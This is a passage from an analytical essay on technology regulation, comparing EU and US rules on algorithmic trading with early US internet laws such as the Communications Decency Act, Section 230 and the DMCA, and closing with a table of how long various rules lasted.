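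- orders must carry a label showing which algorithm produced them;
- exchanges must limit each member's ratio of unexecuted orders to trades.

Germany had already introduced licensing and labelling in a national act in 2013.

### Who wrote Europe's numbers

The directive contained few figures and left the rest to the European Commission, the markets regulator ESMA and the exchanges. They finished in time for the rules to apply from 3 January 2018, more than seven and a half years after the crash. The results below come from ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021).

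| Subject | What the directive fixes | Who sets the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | Fast connections, no human intervention in individual orders, many messages | Commission | On average 2 messages a second in one instrument, or 4 across a trading venue |
| Orders per trade | There must be a limit | Each exchange, using a common formula | 50 to 5,000 for most members; 10,000 to 5 million for market makers |
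| Tick size | Must suit the share's liquidity and usual price gap | ESMA drafts, Commission adopts | A table based on the share's price and number of daily trades |
| Trading halts | Exchanges must be able to stop trading after a sharp movement | Each exchange, under ESMA guidelines | Varies by exchange and instrument |

A message is an order, a quote, a change or a cancellation. Two messages a second in a single share comes to 61,200 over a trading day of 8.5 hours, which is not very high for a computer. A firm would send that many if it kept one order in the book all day and changed it every half-second, as often as Parliament's rule would have allowed. The venue-wide threshold of 122,400 messages a day is even easier to reach. A firm trading 100 liquid shares would meet it by sending one message about each share every 25 seconds. The firm would also have to meet the other two conditions,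 and only messages sent while trading its own money in liquid instruments count.

SOMO, a Dutch research and campaign group, objected that the definition was too broad to be useful. SOMO's *How Europe failed to regulate high frequency trading*, based on a blog post by Benoît Lallemand of the campaign group Finance Watch, said the definition covered over 90% of all financial traders. SOMO argued that nobody would propose strict rules for high-frequency traders because the rules would apply to almost everyone. It noted that Parliament did not object to the Commission's act because it could only have rejected the whole text, including the general operating conditions for investment firms. SOMO also reported that the Dutch regulator's official responsible for high-frequency trading, an expert in preparing technical standards, had gone on to run the industry's largest lobby group.

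Many trading firms also thought the definition covered too many of them, but they wanted it narrowed in their favour. When ESMA consulted the market in 2020 and 2021, many respondents asked it to exclude market makers and firms hedging their clients' trades, and some wanted higher thresholds. The association FIA EPTA (2021) described its members as independent market makers that provide liquidity to exchanges and investors. A couple of respondents wanted a wider definition, arguing that an algorithm is no less risky when it trades for a client. About half were broadly satisfied, and ESMA did not change the definition.

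SOMO's 90% figure looks too high. All high-frequency traders use algorithms and must notify regulators that they do, yet typically only 42% to 60% of members on the largest exchanges had done so. Some may have failed to report, but the gap is wide. High-frequency trading made up around 60% of share trading by value in 2018 and 2019, according to data from 52 trading venues, and very little of bond trading. The earlier estimate of 40% used a different definition, so the two figures do not show growth.

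The definition has also mattered less than either side expected. National regulators told ESMA that no firm had needed a licence solely because it used high-frequency techniques. A firm that wants speed usually joins an exchange or connects directly through a member, and either step already required a licence. The main extra burden on high-frequency traders was to keep more detailed records.

The limits on orders per trade were weak for a different reason. The final rules let exchanges set the maximum, although exchanges earn money from the traders they are supposed to limit. In 2012 the Parliament's committee had wanted the Commission to set it. An exchange divides a member's orders by its trades and subtracts one, so a member that makes 100 trades may send 5,100 orders under a limit of 50 and 500,100 under a limit of 5,000. A market maker with a limit of 5 million could send 163 orders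 every second of the trading day and complete one trade.

In 2020, ESMA proposed that the legislature let it set common maximum limits for each type of instrument. It withdrew the idea after most respondents objected that only an exchange knew its own market well enough to set them. Exchanges reported few or no breaches in 2019. The industry took this as evidence of careful testing, but limits too high to restrain anyone would produce the same result. ESMA warned exchanges not to use their discretion in ways that made the limits redundant.

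Splitting the detail among several texts also caused confusion. A technical standard addressed to exchanges required trading firms to explain how they had tested their algorithms. The standard addressed to the firms did not mention this duty, and some firms seemed not to know about it.

### American safeguards under old statutes

American regulators moved sooner because they already had the powers. Congress added one relevant provision in July 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act banned spoofing in futures markets. The act defined spoofing by the trader's intention to cancel an order and set no minimum time for orders to stay open. Regulators based most other measures on older statutes, chiefly the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which lets the SEC make rules and approve the rules that exchanges write.

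Within weeks of the crash, the SEC and the exchanges agreed to pause trading in a share when its price moved too far. A more precise system began replacing these pauses in 2013. For most of the day, trades in a large company's shares must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42, so an order can no longer reach a placeholder quote of one penny. If the price stays at the edge of this range for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Smaller companies' shares have a wider range.

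In November 2010 the SEC also required brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, including orders from customers who trade directly through the broker's connection. The checks must block orders that exceed credit limits or look like mistakes. The rule did not prevent Knight Capital, a brokerage firm, from losing more than $460 million in 2012 through a coding error in its trading software. The SEC punished the firm under the rule the following year.

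Regulators took nearly five months to publish their account of a crash that lasted minutes. In 2012 the SEC therefore ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared database of orders, quotes and trades in shares and options. The longest dispute has been over who pays its running costs, which were later estimated at more than $250 million a year.

In 2023 the SEC approved a way of dividing the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail database between exchanges and brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, a trade group, challenged the order in court. On 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court struck it down as "arbitrary and capricious", the legal phrase for a decision an agency has not properly justified. ThinkAdvisor's *Citadel Securities Wins Case on SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025) reported that exchanges could pass their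 share on to brokers, so trading firms might have ended up paying for everything. The court suspended its ruling to give the SEC time to reconsider and left the database in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025).

The SEC then approved a two-year interim plan that splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker, and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The same two challengers sued again. In May, SIFMA, the securities industry's main association, asked the court for permission to file a brief supporting them and their request to suspend the order (*Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae*, 2026).

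By then the SEC was reconsidering the whole system. In April 2026 it asked the public about costs, privacy, civil liberties and cybersecurity. In August its chairman, Paul Atkins, said it planned to rescind the 2012 rule, according to Roland's *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (2026). Under a formal proposal issued on 20 November, the SEC would take over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations that now run it, and Congress would pay for it through the SEC's budget. Comments are open until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Nasdaq, Citadel and SIFMA had all supported public funding, which would spare them the cost. It would also give Congress a control it has lacked, because a later majority could let the system decline by refusing the money.

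The proposal would require most firms to keep the clocks that time their trades accurate to within 50 milliseconds. A fast firm can place and cancel many orders in that time, so two firms' records may not show which acted first. The EU requires high-frequency traders' clocks to be accurate to within 100 microseconds, which is 500 times as strict.

### Regulation AT

The CFTC tried to write detailed rules for automated trading in futures, where the 2010 crash had begun. It asked for ideas in 2013 and published a proposal, Regulation Automated Trading or "Regulation AT", on 17 December 2015. All the commissioners had voted to issue it. It had three main parts:

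- *Risk controls.* The trading firm, its broker and the exchange would each have to check orders before they could trade. The proposal said what kinds of checks to use.
- *Registration.* Some automated trading firms would have to register with the CFTC for the first time, although they held no customers' money.
- *Source code.* Firms would have to preserve the code of their trading programs and show it to the CFTC on request, without a subpoena, a formal legal demand that the recipient can contest in court.

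The CFTC received 54 comment letters, and the objections covered all three parts of its proposal. In June 2016 it held a public round table and reopened the comment period, which brought 19 more letters, all expressing concern. In November it issued a revised version that cut the levels of risk control from three to two and changed the provisions on registration and code. Commenters still called it too prescriptive and said its benefits did not justify the costs. The commission took no further step on it for more than three years.

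On 29 June 2020 the CFTC withdrew both versions by three votes to two (*Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*, 2020). It also rejected their policies, including registration and access to code without a subpoena. In their place the majority proposed three principles for exchanges, which the commission adopted that December. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions caused by electronic trading, put risk controls on all electronic orders, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Its measures must be objectively reasonable.

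Heath Tarbert, the chairman, argued that Regulation AT would have fixed a 2015 list of controls in law, although futures trading had since grown by more than half and computers had become much faster. He also thought that exchanges understood the risks better than the regulator did and had strong reason to keep their own systems from failing. This is the standard argument for delegating to an expert with little bias. It reasonably describes an exchange that fears a breakdown, but it fits less well when an exchange is deciding how much message traffic to allow from its best customers. Brian Quintenz, who voted with him, said that the principles merely codified what exchanges already did, and called the demand for source code probably unconstitutional.

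Rostin Behnam, who dissented, asked what use the new rules were if the exchanges already complied with them. The rules defined none of their key terms, so he thought traders could not know what would count as reasonable, and that the CFTC had given itself a "blank check" to decide after something had gone wrong. He pointed out that data traffic in Eurodollar futures, which are bets on interest rates, had reportedly risen tenfold in September and October 2019. The exchange responded by raising its penalties for excessive messages and cutting off repeat offenders. Behnam said it had acted well but that compulsory limits on messages could have prevented the episode. Tarbert's side could equally cite the episode as an exchange correcting a problem within weeks, something the commission had not managed in seven years.

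Dan Berkovitz, the other dissenter, supported asking for comments on the principles but saw no reason to discard the older work. Some parts of Regulation AT may have been "a bridge too far", he said, but others were worth keeping. The commission could have dropped the source-code provision and kept the risk controls, and Behnam made a similar suggestion.

In Europe, the directive itself lets regulators ask firms for information about their trading algorithms. The American commission tried to create a broader power by regulation, without a new statute, and never settled objections about property and constitutional rights. A vote in Congress would not have removed the constitutional question, but the commission would not have had to defend the choice alone.

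### What the rules changed

The directive required the Commission to report on its algorithmic trading rules by March 2020, after consulting ESMA. The pandemic and Britain's departure from the EU delayed the work, and ESMA finished its review in September 2021. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA publishes MiFID II review report on algorithmic trading* (2021), ESMA concluded that "no fundamental issues" had emerged. Much of the evidence was the opinion of exchanges and trading firms, several of which asked ESMA to change nothing without a thorough analysis of costs, but ESMA had better evidence on some rules.

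Before 2018, European exchanges could compete for business by offering ever smaller price steps, known as tick sizes. A trader could then get ahead in the queue by improving a price by a trivial amount, and others had to respond. In 2018, a new table set minimum tick sizes for all the exchanges. France's markets regulator, the AMF, studied French trading some months later and found that orders stayed in the book longer, trades were larger, and traders sent fewer orders for each trade. Trading in smaller companies' shares also grew. Parliament had voted for the half-second rule because it wanted orders to last longer, and the new tick sizes achieved this without forbidding anyone to cancel.

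Denmark's regulator found that the cost of trading the largest companies' shares fell after the change, but said other developments might explain part of the fall. It found a negligible effect on smaller companies' shares, at least for trades below 500,000 kroner. Some market participants still said the steps were too small for Nordic shares and medium-sized companies, while others said larger steps had widened the gap between buying and selling prices and made trading more expensive for small investors.

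The table was also fairly easy to repair. It based each share's step on how often the share traded in Europe, which made the steps too large for foreign shares traded mostly outside Europe. ESMA proposed a correction in December 2018, and the Commission adopted it in February 2019. Another gap let firms that trade with clients from their own holdings, outside an exchange, offer finer prices than exchanges were allowed to. The Commission closed part of this gap by amending its own rules, and the legislature wrote the change into law in 2019.

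In April 2012, before Parliament voted, Canada's regulator and the Italian exchange introduced charges to reduce cancellations. Canada's regulator charged firms according to the number of messages they sent. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan compared trading before and after the change and found that fast traders became less active and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. The Italian exchange charged members that sent too many orders for each trade, and Sylvain Friederich and Richard Payne found that fewer shares were then on offer in the order book. These studies support Deutsche Börse's warning about the half-second rule, though a trader facing a charge can still pay to cancel an order immediately, which the half-second minimum would forbid.

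Early in the pandemic, Europe's circuit breakers halted trading about 2,400 times in the second week of March 2020 and 4,000 times in the third, compared with a long-term average of around 150 a week. Trading otherwise continued with few operational problems. National regulators said the halts had worked as expected, though nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without them.

The American price bands worked less well on 24 August 2015, when they triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds, mostly in the first hour. Many of the funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders could not price a fund while some of its shares were paused. The bands prevented another round of trades at a penny but added to the confusion, and the exchanges later changed how trading resumes after a pause.

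The European rules worked less well when an exchange failed. Deutsche Börse's trading system stopped in April and July 2020, and Euronext's in October, which interrupted trading in Amsterdam, Brussels, Dublin, Lisbon and Paris. Other venues stayed open, but trading on them fell by the same proportion as on the failed exchange. Many algorithms take prices only from the main exchange, and traders did not know whether their earlier orders still stood. ESMA suggested requiring algorithms to use at least two sources of prices, but very few respondents agreed, and ESMA dropped the idea.

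A technical standard also required exchanges to plan to restart within about two hours. Many traders wanted the figure deleted because, they said, it encouraged exchanges to reopen before they had solved the problem. ESMA kept it but said it might reconsider. Changing the number would require a consultation and an amended standard, but not a vote on the directive.

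## Why did some early internet laws last and others fall?

Congress delegated very little authority in its first internet laws. Between February 1996 and October 1998 it passed two bans on exposing children to sexual material online, a short provision that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, and a copyright act. Courts blocked both bans before prosecutors could use them. The protection for websites and the copyright act were still in force in December 2026.

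### A ban on indecency

Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, proposed the first ban in 1995. In its final form, the Communications Decency Act threatened up to two years in prison for anyone who sent "indecent" material to a person they knew was under 18, or displayed "patently offensive" sexual material online where a minor could see it. People had a defence if they took reasonable and effective steps to keep minors out, such as demanding a credit card number. The Federal Communications Commission, an expert agency, could describe suitable steps, but the act, reproduced in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Decision in ACLU v. Reno trial* (1996), gave it no power to approve or enforce them.

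Exon (1996), in *The Communications Decency Act*, reasoned from familiar places, writing that most people would call the police if they saw someone let a child browse through an adult bookstore. According to Thaler (1995), in *From the Senate floor*, Exon also printed explicit pictures from the web, put them in a blue folder and invited colleagues to his desk to see them. The pictures showed senators that such material existed, but not how often children came across it or whether a website could distinguish a child from an adult.

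Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont proposed instead that the Justice Department first study how far existing obscenity law applied to computer networks (Congressional Record). The Senate chose Exon's version, 84 to 16, on 14 June 1995. No committee had held a hearing on it. The first Senate hearing on children's access to such material took place on 24 July, almost six weeks after the vote, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group (CDT 1995). Cox (2020), who opposed the ban as a California congressman, cites a survey from the same week in which 52% of the senators who voted for it had no internet connection.

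### The student's study

On 26 June 1995 Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa, who had a bill of his own, told the Senate about a "remarkable study" from Carnegie Mellon University. He said that researchers had surveyed 900,000 images and that 83.5% of all photographs on the internet were pornographic. The Congressional Record's *Cyberporn* (1995) contains his speech and the *Time* magazine cover story that had publicised the study that week.

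Grassley had combined two unrelated numbers. The 900,000 were listings from private "adult" bulletin boards, which users dialled into by telephone and paid for. The 83.5% was the share of pornography among pictures posted in a typical week to Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups. Most Usenet messages had no pictures, and only 3% of all messages were pornographic image files, according to AP's *Internet Porn Survey Debated* (1995). Usenet made up 11.5% of internet traffic, so Wordyard (1995) roughly estimated pornography's share of the total at 3% of 11.5%, or about 0.35%. It added that Marty Rimm, who wrote the study, put the share at 2.5% because image files are large.

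Rimm was an undergraduate, and his paper had appeared in a law journal. Philip Elmer-DeWitt, who wrote the cover story, told AP that his draft had included a sentence distinguishing the bulletin boards from the internet, but that he cut it because he had to remove 50 lines. In *Finding Marty Rimm* (2015), he called the story the worst of his career "by far".

Outsiders exposed the errors within weeks. Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt University posted a detailed critique online, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation got copies of the study to academics and reporters. Grassley had planned to make Rimm a star witness at the July hearing, but according to EFF's *"Cyberporn" Hearing and Exposure of Flaws in Rimm Study* (1995), Rimm was dropped from the witness list, and Grassley told the hearing that the study was "under review as it should be".

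The Senate voted twelve days before Grassley's speech, so the study cannot explain the vote, and the study's collapse did not undo it. The House passed a telecommunications bill without Exon's ban. When negotiators merged the two bills, the Senate's side insisted on keeping the ban because 84 senators did not want to explain why they had changed their minds about pornography. Cox, who wanted the ban removed, describes the outcome as logrolling. President Clinton signed the combined act on 8 February 1996 and predicted that the courts would not uphold the ban.

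### How three judges learned about the internet

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the same day. Congress seems to have expected this, since the act provided for a special three-judge court to hear constitutional challenges quickly. The attorney general agreed not to prosecute anyone for displaying offensive material until that court ruled.

The judges knew no more about computer networks than most senators did, but court procedure helped them learn. The parties agreed on the basic facts in writing, and those became the first 48 findings in the court's decision. Witnesses submitted their evidence as sworn statements, so the judges could spend most of five days in March and April hearing lawyers cross-examine the witnesses. According to the ACLU, fifteen witnesses for the challengers explained the technology and how people used it.

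The government's lawyers agreed to some facts that hurt their case, including that no single body ran the internet and that nobody could feasibly control all the information on it. They also chose not to defend a clause of the act that made it a crime to send information about abortion online.

The two sides disagreed about whether websites could check a visitor's age. Exon thought they could, since some sites already asked for credit cards or passwords, and that the network's design was "infinitely changeable" in any case. The court found the checks were too expensive for most people who published without charging, and that no effective method existed for e-mail, chat rooms or discussion groups. On 11 June 1996, four months after the signing, it blocked the ban.

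On 26 June 1997, in *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court upheld a lower court's ruling against the Communications Decency Act's restrictions on indecent online speech. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a law meant to protect children had suppressed a large amount of speech that adults had a right to send and receive. The law was vague and carried criminal penalties. A person who wrote about birth control or prison rape in an open forum could not know whether a prosecutor would call the text indecent, or whether a 17-year-old was reading. Parents could use filtering software, which restricted adults much less. Stevens also faulted Congress for the lack of hearings and detailed findings. The justices left the separate ban on obscene material in place because the Constitution does not protect obscenity. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, would also have kept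 the indecency ban where an adult knowingly wrote only to minors.

Exon's technical prediction has held up better than his law. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes commercial websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. By then websites could buy age checks from specialist firms. The Texas law was also narrower than Exon's, because it did not cover e-mail, chat or non-commercial sites. Complying with Exon's law depended on a tool that most speakers did not have in 1996, and nobody had the power to postpone the duty until they had it.

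### Section 230

The same act contained the provision now known as Section 230, which Cox wrote with Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon. Two New York rulings prompted it. In 1991 a judge held that the online service CompuServe was not responsible for what its users posted, because it did not review the posts. In 1995 another judge held that its rival Prodigy was responsible, because Prodigy enforced rules of good behaviour. A company could therefore protect itself by not moderating posts. The House adopted the Cox-Wyden text by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995.

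Section 230 gives online services two protections:

- *For what they leave up.* A court may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided.
- *For what they take down.* A service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects it.

Neither protection applies to federal crimes or to copyright and other intellectual property. Anyone who helps create or develop illegal content loses protection for it.

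These provisions contain no technical detail, but they depend on two assumptions about technology. The first is that a service receives far more material than it could check in advance, which was already plausible in 1995 and is obvious now. The second is that a judge can separate the person who made a post from the service that carried it. Software that chooses what to show each user has made this harder. In August 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that TikTok could not use Section 230 as a defense against a lawsuit by a mother whose ten-year-old daughter had died after the app recommended a video of a choking "challenge", because the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. Chatbots make the separation harder still because they write the text themselves, and Cox and Wyden have both said that the law was not meant to cover them.

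Courts did much to widen the protection that Section 230 gave internet companies. An anonymous America Online user had attached Kenneth Zeran's telephone number to advertisements for T-shirts that mocked the Oklahoma City bombing. Strangers threatened Zeran, and he asked the company to remove the posts. Under older law, a bookshop that knew it was selling libellous material could be liable for it. In 1997 an appeals court held that Section 230 protected America Online even after it had received a complaint, reasoning that companies would otherwise delete anything that anyone complained about. Congress had not settled the point in the text, and other appeals courts followed this reading, so it came to apply in most of the country.

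Cox thinks people exaggerate the courts' generosity. He cites cases in which sites lost protection, including a flatmate-finding site that lost it in 2008 because its own questionnaire asked about sex and family status. The ruling that caused the most anger came in 2016, when an appeals court dismissed claims by women who said traffickers had advertised them on Backpage, a classified advertising site, when they were minors. Cox calls it an outlier that resulted partly from poor pleading, since the women's lawyers had not argued that Backpage helped to write the advertisements. When new plaintiffs made that argument, a judge let a claim proceed. Cox is defending his own law, but the two Backpage cases support him on this point.

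In 2018, rather than wait for the courts to correct themselves, Congress removed Section 230's protection against certain sex-trafficking claims, by 388 votes to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate. Craigslist, another classified site, closed its personal advertisements within days of the Senate vote. The FBI seized Backpage under existing laws before the president signed the act. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office reported, in a study the act required, that prosecutors had used the new criminal offence only once.

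In December 2025, ten senators, five from each party, introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would go much further by repealing the whole section two years after enactment. One of them, Grassley, had recommended Rimm's study thirty years earlier. A campaigner for the bill told California Insider that the delay would give legislators two years to agree on a replacement. If they fail, the law returns to something like the Prodigy rule. Opponents expect platforms either to delete too much or to stop moderating, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on changes to the law on 18 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026). Medill reported that even Richard Blumenthal, a co-sponsor of the repeal, said his children's online safety bill might have a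 better chance of reaching the floor.

### Why Section 230 survived

Section 230 does not name any machine, file format or company, so it applied to review sites, video-sharing sites and social networks as they appeared. Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, writes that it has proved more resilient than any alternative, though Congress wrote it before social media existed in its present form.

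General wording cannot be the whole explanation, however. Exon's ban on displaying offensive material applied to anyone who used an "interactive computer service", the same broad term that Section 230 uses. Both provisions were in the same part of the same act, yet the ban fell within seventeen months and Section 230 has lasted for thirty years. The ban threatened millions of people with prison unless they did something that most of them could not do, while Section 230 required nothing of anybody. Opponents of Section 230 also had little to challenge in court, since the people it harmed were individuals who lost lawsuits, and the Constitution rarely guarantees a right to sue a particular defendant.

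The other common explanation is that a powerful industry depended on the law and defended it. By Cox's account, industry did not create Section 230. No company or lobbyist contacted him, and Prodigy and CompuServe stayed silent throughout. But the law made it cheap to build businesses on material that users supply, and by 2020 more than 85% of American businesses with websites relied on such material, according to figures he cites. The explanation also fits the 2018 trafficking bill well. The bill began to move quickly after the trade association of the largest internet companies dropped its opposition in late 2017, and it remains the only significant cut Congress has made to the law.

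Disagreement among its critics has also helped the law last. Many on the left want platforms to remove more content, and many on the right want them to remove less. Each side can find votes for repeal, but a majority for any particular replacement is much harder to find. The law's general wording probably explains why it kept working as the technology changed. Industry support and divided opponents better explain why legislators didn't repeal it once many people wanted them to.

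### The second ban and its commission

Congress tried to repair Exon's ban in October 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act. The act applied only to commercial publishers on the World Wide Web and replaced "indecent" with "harmful to minors", a term adapted from the Supreme Court's definition of obscenity. Offenders faced up to six months in prison and fines up to $50,000 a day. Asking for a credit card or an adult identification number was again a defence. A federal judge, Lowell Reed, stopped enforcement on 19 November, as the ACLU's *Judge Halts Enforcement of Internet Censorship Law* (1998) announced.

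The act also set up an expert commission to study ways of keeping such material from children. Most of its members came from internet businesses. The commission could only advise, and Congress had written the ban before receiving its report. In October 2000 the commission recommended public education, better tools for parents and more money to enforce existing law. It also scored methods for effectiveness, giving 7.4 to filters run by an internet provider, 6.5 to filters on a family's own computer, 5.9 to adult identification numbers and 5.5 to credit card checks.

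In 2004 the Supreme Court kept Reed's order in place by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion cited those scores, which Congress had commissioned, as evidence that filters worked better than the statute's own method while restricting adults less. The justices also noted that the factual findings were five years old, and sent the case back so that the trial court could update them. After a full trial, Reed blocked the act permanently in 2007. The litigation ended in January 2009, when the Supreme Court declined to hear a last appeal, after ten years in which the ban never took effect.

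The same spending bill contained the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which fared much better. The act requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. It left the details, including the acceptable forms of consent, to the Federal Trade Commission, which issued its rule in 1999 and revised it in 2013 and 2025. The 2025 revision added biometric data such as fingerprints and voiceprints. Delegation is not the only reason this law lasted, since privacy rules interfere less directly with speech than a ban on content does, but it allowed the law to cover voiceprints without another vote in Congress.

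### A safe harbour for copyright

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, also enacted in October 1998, gave online services a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability if they met stated conditions. Film and record companies negotiated most of its terms with telephone and internet companies, while members of Congress pressed them to settle. The negotiators knew the technology, but none of them represented ordinary users.

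A service that hosts users' files must not know that particular files infringe copyright. It must name an agent to receive complaints, have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat offenders, and follow this procedure:

1. The copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the file.
2. The service removes the file promptly and tells the user.
3. The user may send a counter-notice stating that the removal was a mistake.
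4. The service restores the file after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has gone to court.

A service needs no legal or technical judgement to remove a file after a copyright complaint, but it usually removes the file whether or not the complaint is right. Section 230 let America Online ignore Zeran's complaint, but if he had owned the copyright in the posts, the company would have had to remove them or lose its protection from copyright liability.

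Congress also tried to provide for better technology. To keep the safe harbour, services must accommodate any "standard technical measures" for identifying copyrighted works that copyright owners and services have developed by broad consensus in an open process. No measure has qualified. Nobody had a duty to convene the process, and services had no reason to agree to something that would bind them. YouTube instead built its own system, which compares uploaded videos with samples that copyright owners supply, and it sets the system's rules.

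After a study of several years, the Copyright Office concluded in 2020 that the balance had tilted against copyright owners, but it did not recommend replacing the system. Congress has left the core of the safe harbour alone, and in 2025 it copied the idea in the Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent.

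### Exemptions that expire every three years

Another part of the copyright act forbids people to break digital locks, such as the encryption on a DVD, even when they want to use the work lawfully. Members could not predict which lawful uses the ban would block. They delayed it for two years and delegated the exceptions to the Library of Congress, which contains the Copyright Office. The procedure has run every three years or so since 2000:

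1. *Petitions.* The Copyright Office invites people to propose exemptions. Since the round that ended in 2018, supporters of an existing exemption can ask for renewal with a short statement that the need continues.
2. *Consultation.* Supporters and opponents of new proposals exchange written evidence, and the office holds hearings. Its head, the Register of Copyrights, must also consult the telecommunications agency in the Department of Commerce.
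3. *Recommendation.* The Register advises whether the ban is hurting lawful uses of a kind of work, or is likely to do so in the next three years. She has to weigh the effects on teaching, research, criticism and the market for the work.
4. *Rule.* The Librarian of Congress decides, and nearly always follows the Register.
5. *Expiry.* Every exemption lapses after three years unless the Librarian grants it again.

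Expiry gives Congress's delegate a regular chance to correct mistakes, but it can also take away a freedom without anyone deciding that the freedom was harmful.

American carriers sold phones with software that stopped them from working on a rival's network. Removing the lock could violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on bypassing access controls, because a phone's software is a copyrighted work. The Librarian of Congress exempted unlocking in 2006 and renewed the exemption in 2010. In the 2012 round, consumer advocates, smaller carriers and the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency supported another renewal, while the main wireless trade association objected. The Register of Copyrights found that customers could now easily buy unlocked phones and that many carriers would unlock old ones on request, so the supporters had not proved enough harm. In October 2012 the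 Librarian let the exemption continue only for phones acquired before 26 January 2013.

More than 114,000 people signed a petition asking the White House to make unlocking cell phones legal, and in March 2013 the White House agreed with them. The Library of Congress replied that its procedure was not meant to replace a wider debate on public policy. This was fair, because the Register of Copyrights had to ask whether a copyright rule impeded lawful uses, while the petitioners cared about competition between telephone companies, on which the Copyright Office had no special expertise. Members of Congress did not need that expertise to decide whether people should be able to take their own phones to another network.

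In the summer of 2014 both houses passed a short act without a recorded vote, and President Obama signed it on 1 August. The act overruled the Librarian by restoring the 2010 exemption, allowed owners to have someone else unlock their phones, and required the Librarian to consider tablets and other devices in the next round. It did not make the exemption permanent or change the procedure for granting exemptions. The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2015, extended it to tablets and wearable devices, and has kept it since.

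In the latest round, which ended in October 2024, the Librarian, then Carla Hayden, renewed nearly all the existing exemptions until October 2027. She also added one for repairing commercial food equipment, which owners of unreliable ice cream machines had wanted. The Librarian can exempt only the act of breaking a lock, and the law still forbids selling most tools for doing it, so an owner may be allowed to repair a machine but have no lawful way to buy the software needed. Hayden refused an exemption for researchers who test generative AI systems for bias and other faults, although the Commerce Department's agency had favoured one. The Register reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of user accounts, not from the ban on breaking locks.

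The procedure may prove more stable than the tenure of the officials who run it. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed Hayden and then the Register, Shira Perlmutter, who sued over her removal.

### The European parallel

The European Union's e-commerce directive of 2000, like the American copyright act, protected companies that merely transmit or store other people's material. A host kept its protection if it acted promptly after learning that something was illegal. The directive applied this rule to defamation, piracy and every other kind of illegal content, while American law has different rules for different kinds. It also forbade governments to impose a general duty to monitor users. It set out no detailed procedure for complaints, so countries handled them differently.

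In 2022 the EU replaced these provisions with the Digital Services Act, which kept the protections for hosts and the ban on general monitoring almost unchanged. The act added a common procedure for complaints, reasons for users whose posts a service removes, and a way to appeal, all of which the directive had lacked. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, pay for independent audits every year and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission supervises these platforms and has written the detailed rules on audits and data access in delegated acts. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, its first penalty under the act. Part of the fine was for obstructing researchers who wanted data that outsiders need to check a platform's claims about itself.

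## Which arrangements lasted, and what explains it?

The 21 rules and proposals below cover all four technologies and include the failures. Fourteen are durable. Thirteen of these lasted ten years or more, and the EU trading rules, at nearly nine years, have been revised through their own procedure. Years in force are counted to December 2026. The list omits a few measures, such as Germany's gene technology act, so the totals are rough.

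| Rule | Who held the knowledge | Who decided | How it could be revised | Years in force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines, 1976 | University biologists | NIH director, on a committee's advice | Public proposal, committee debate, director's decision | 50 | In force; NIH published a draft replacement in 2026 |
| US recombinant DNA bills, 1977–78 | University biologists | Congress | Regulations by the health secretary (1978 bill) | 0 | No floor vote |
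| British laboratory regulations, 1978 | Biologists, safety inspectors | Minister, on a specialist commission's proposal | New regulations | 48 | In force, in a 2014 version |
| EU law on releasing GMOs, 1990 | Biologists, plant breeders | Governments and Parliament | New EU legislation | 36 | In force; easier rules for many edited plants from 2028 |
| Data Encryption Standard, 1977 | NSA, IBM | Federal government | New standard | 24 | AES replaced it |
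| Computer Security Act, 1987 | NSA | Congress; NIST for standards | New standards; new statute for the rest | 15 | A 2002 statute replaced most of it and kept NIST in charge |
| AES, 2001 | Academic cryptographers, NSA | NIST, after an open contest | New standard | 25 | In force |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, 2006 | NSA | NIST | Revised standard | 7 | NIST dropped it |
| Key escrow, 1993 | NSA, software companies | White House and agencies | Executive decision | 6 | The administration gave it up in 1999 |
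| Wiretap law (CALEA), 1994 | Telephone companies, FBI | Congress; industry and FCC for details | Industry standards, FCC rules | 32 | In force |
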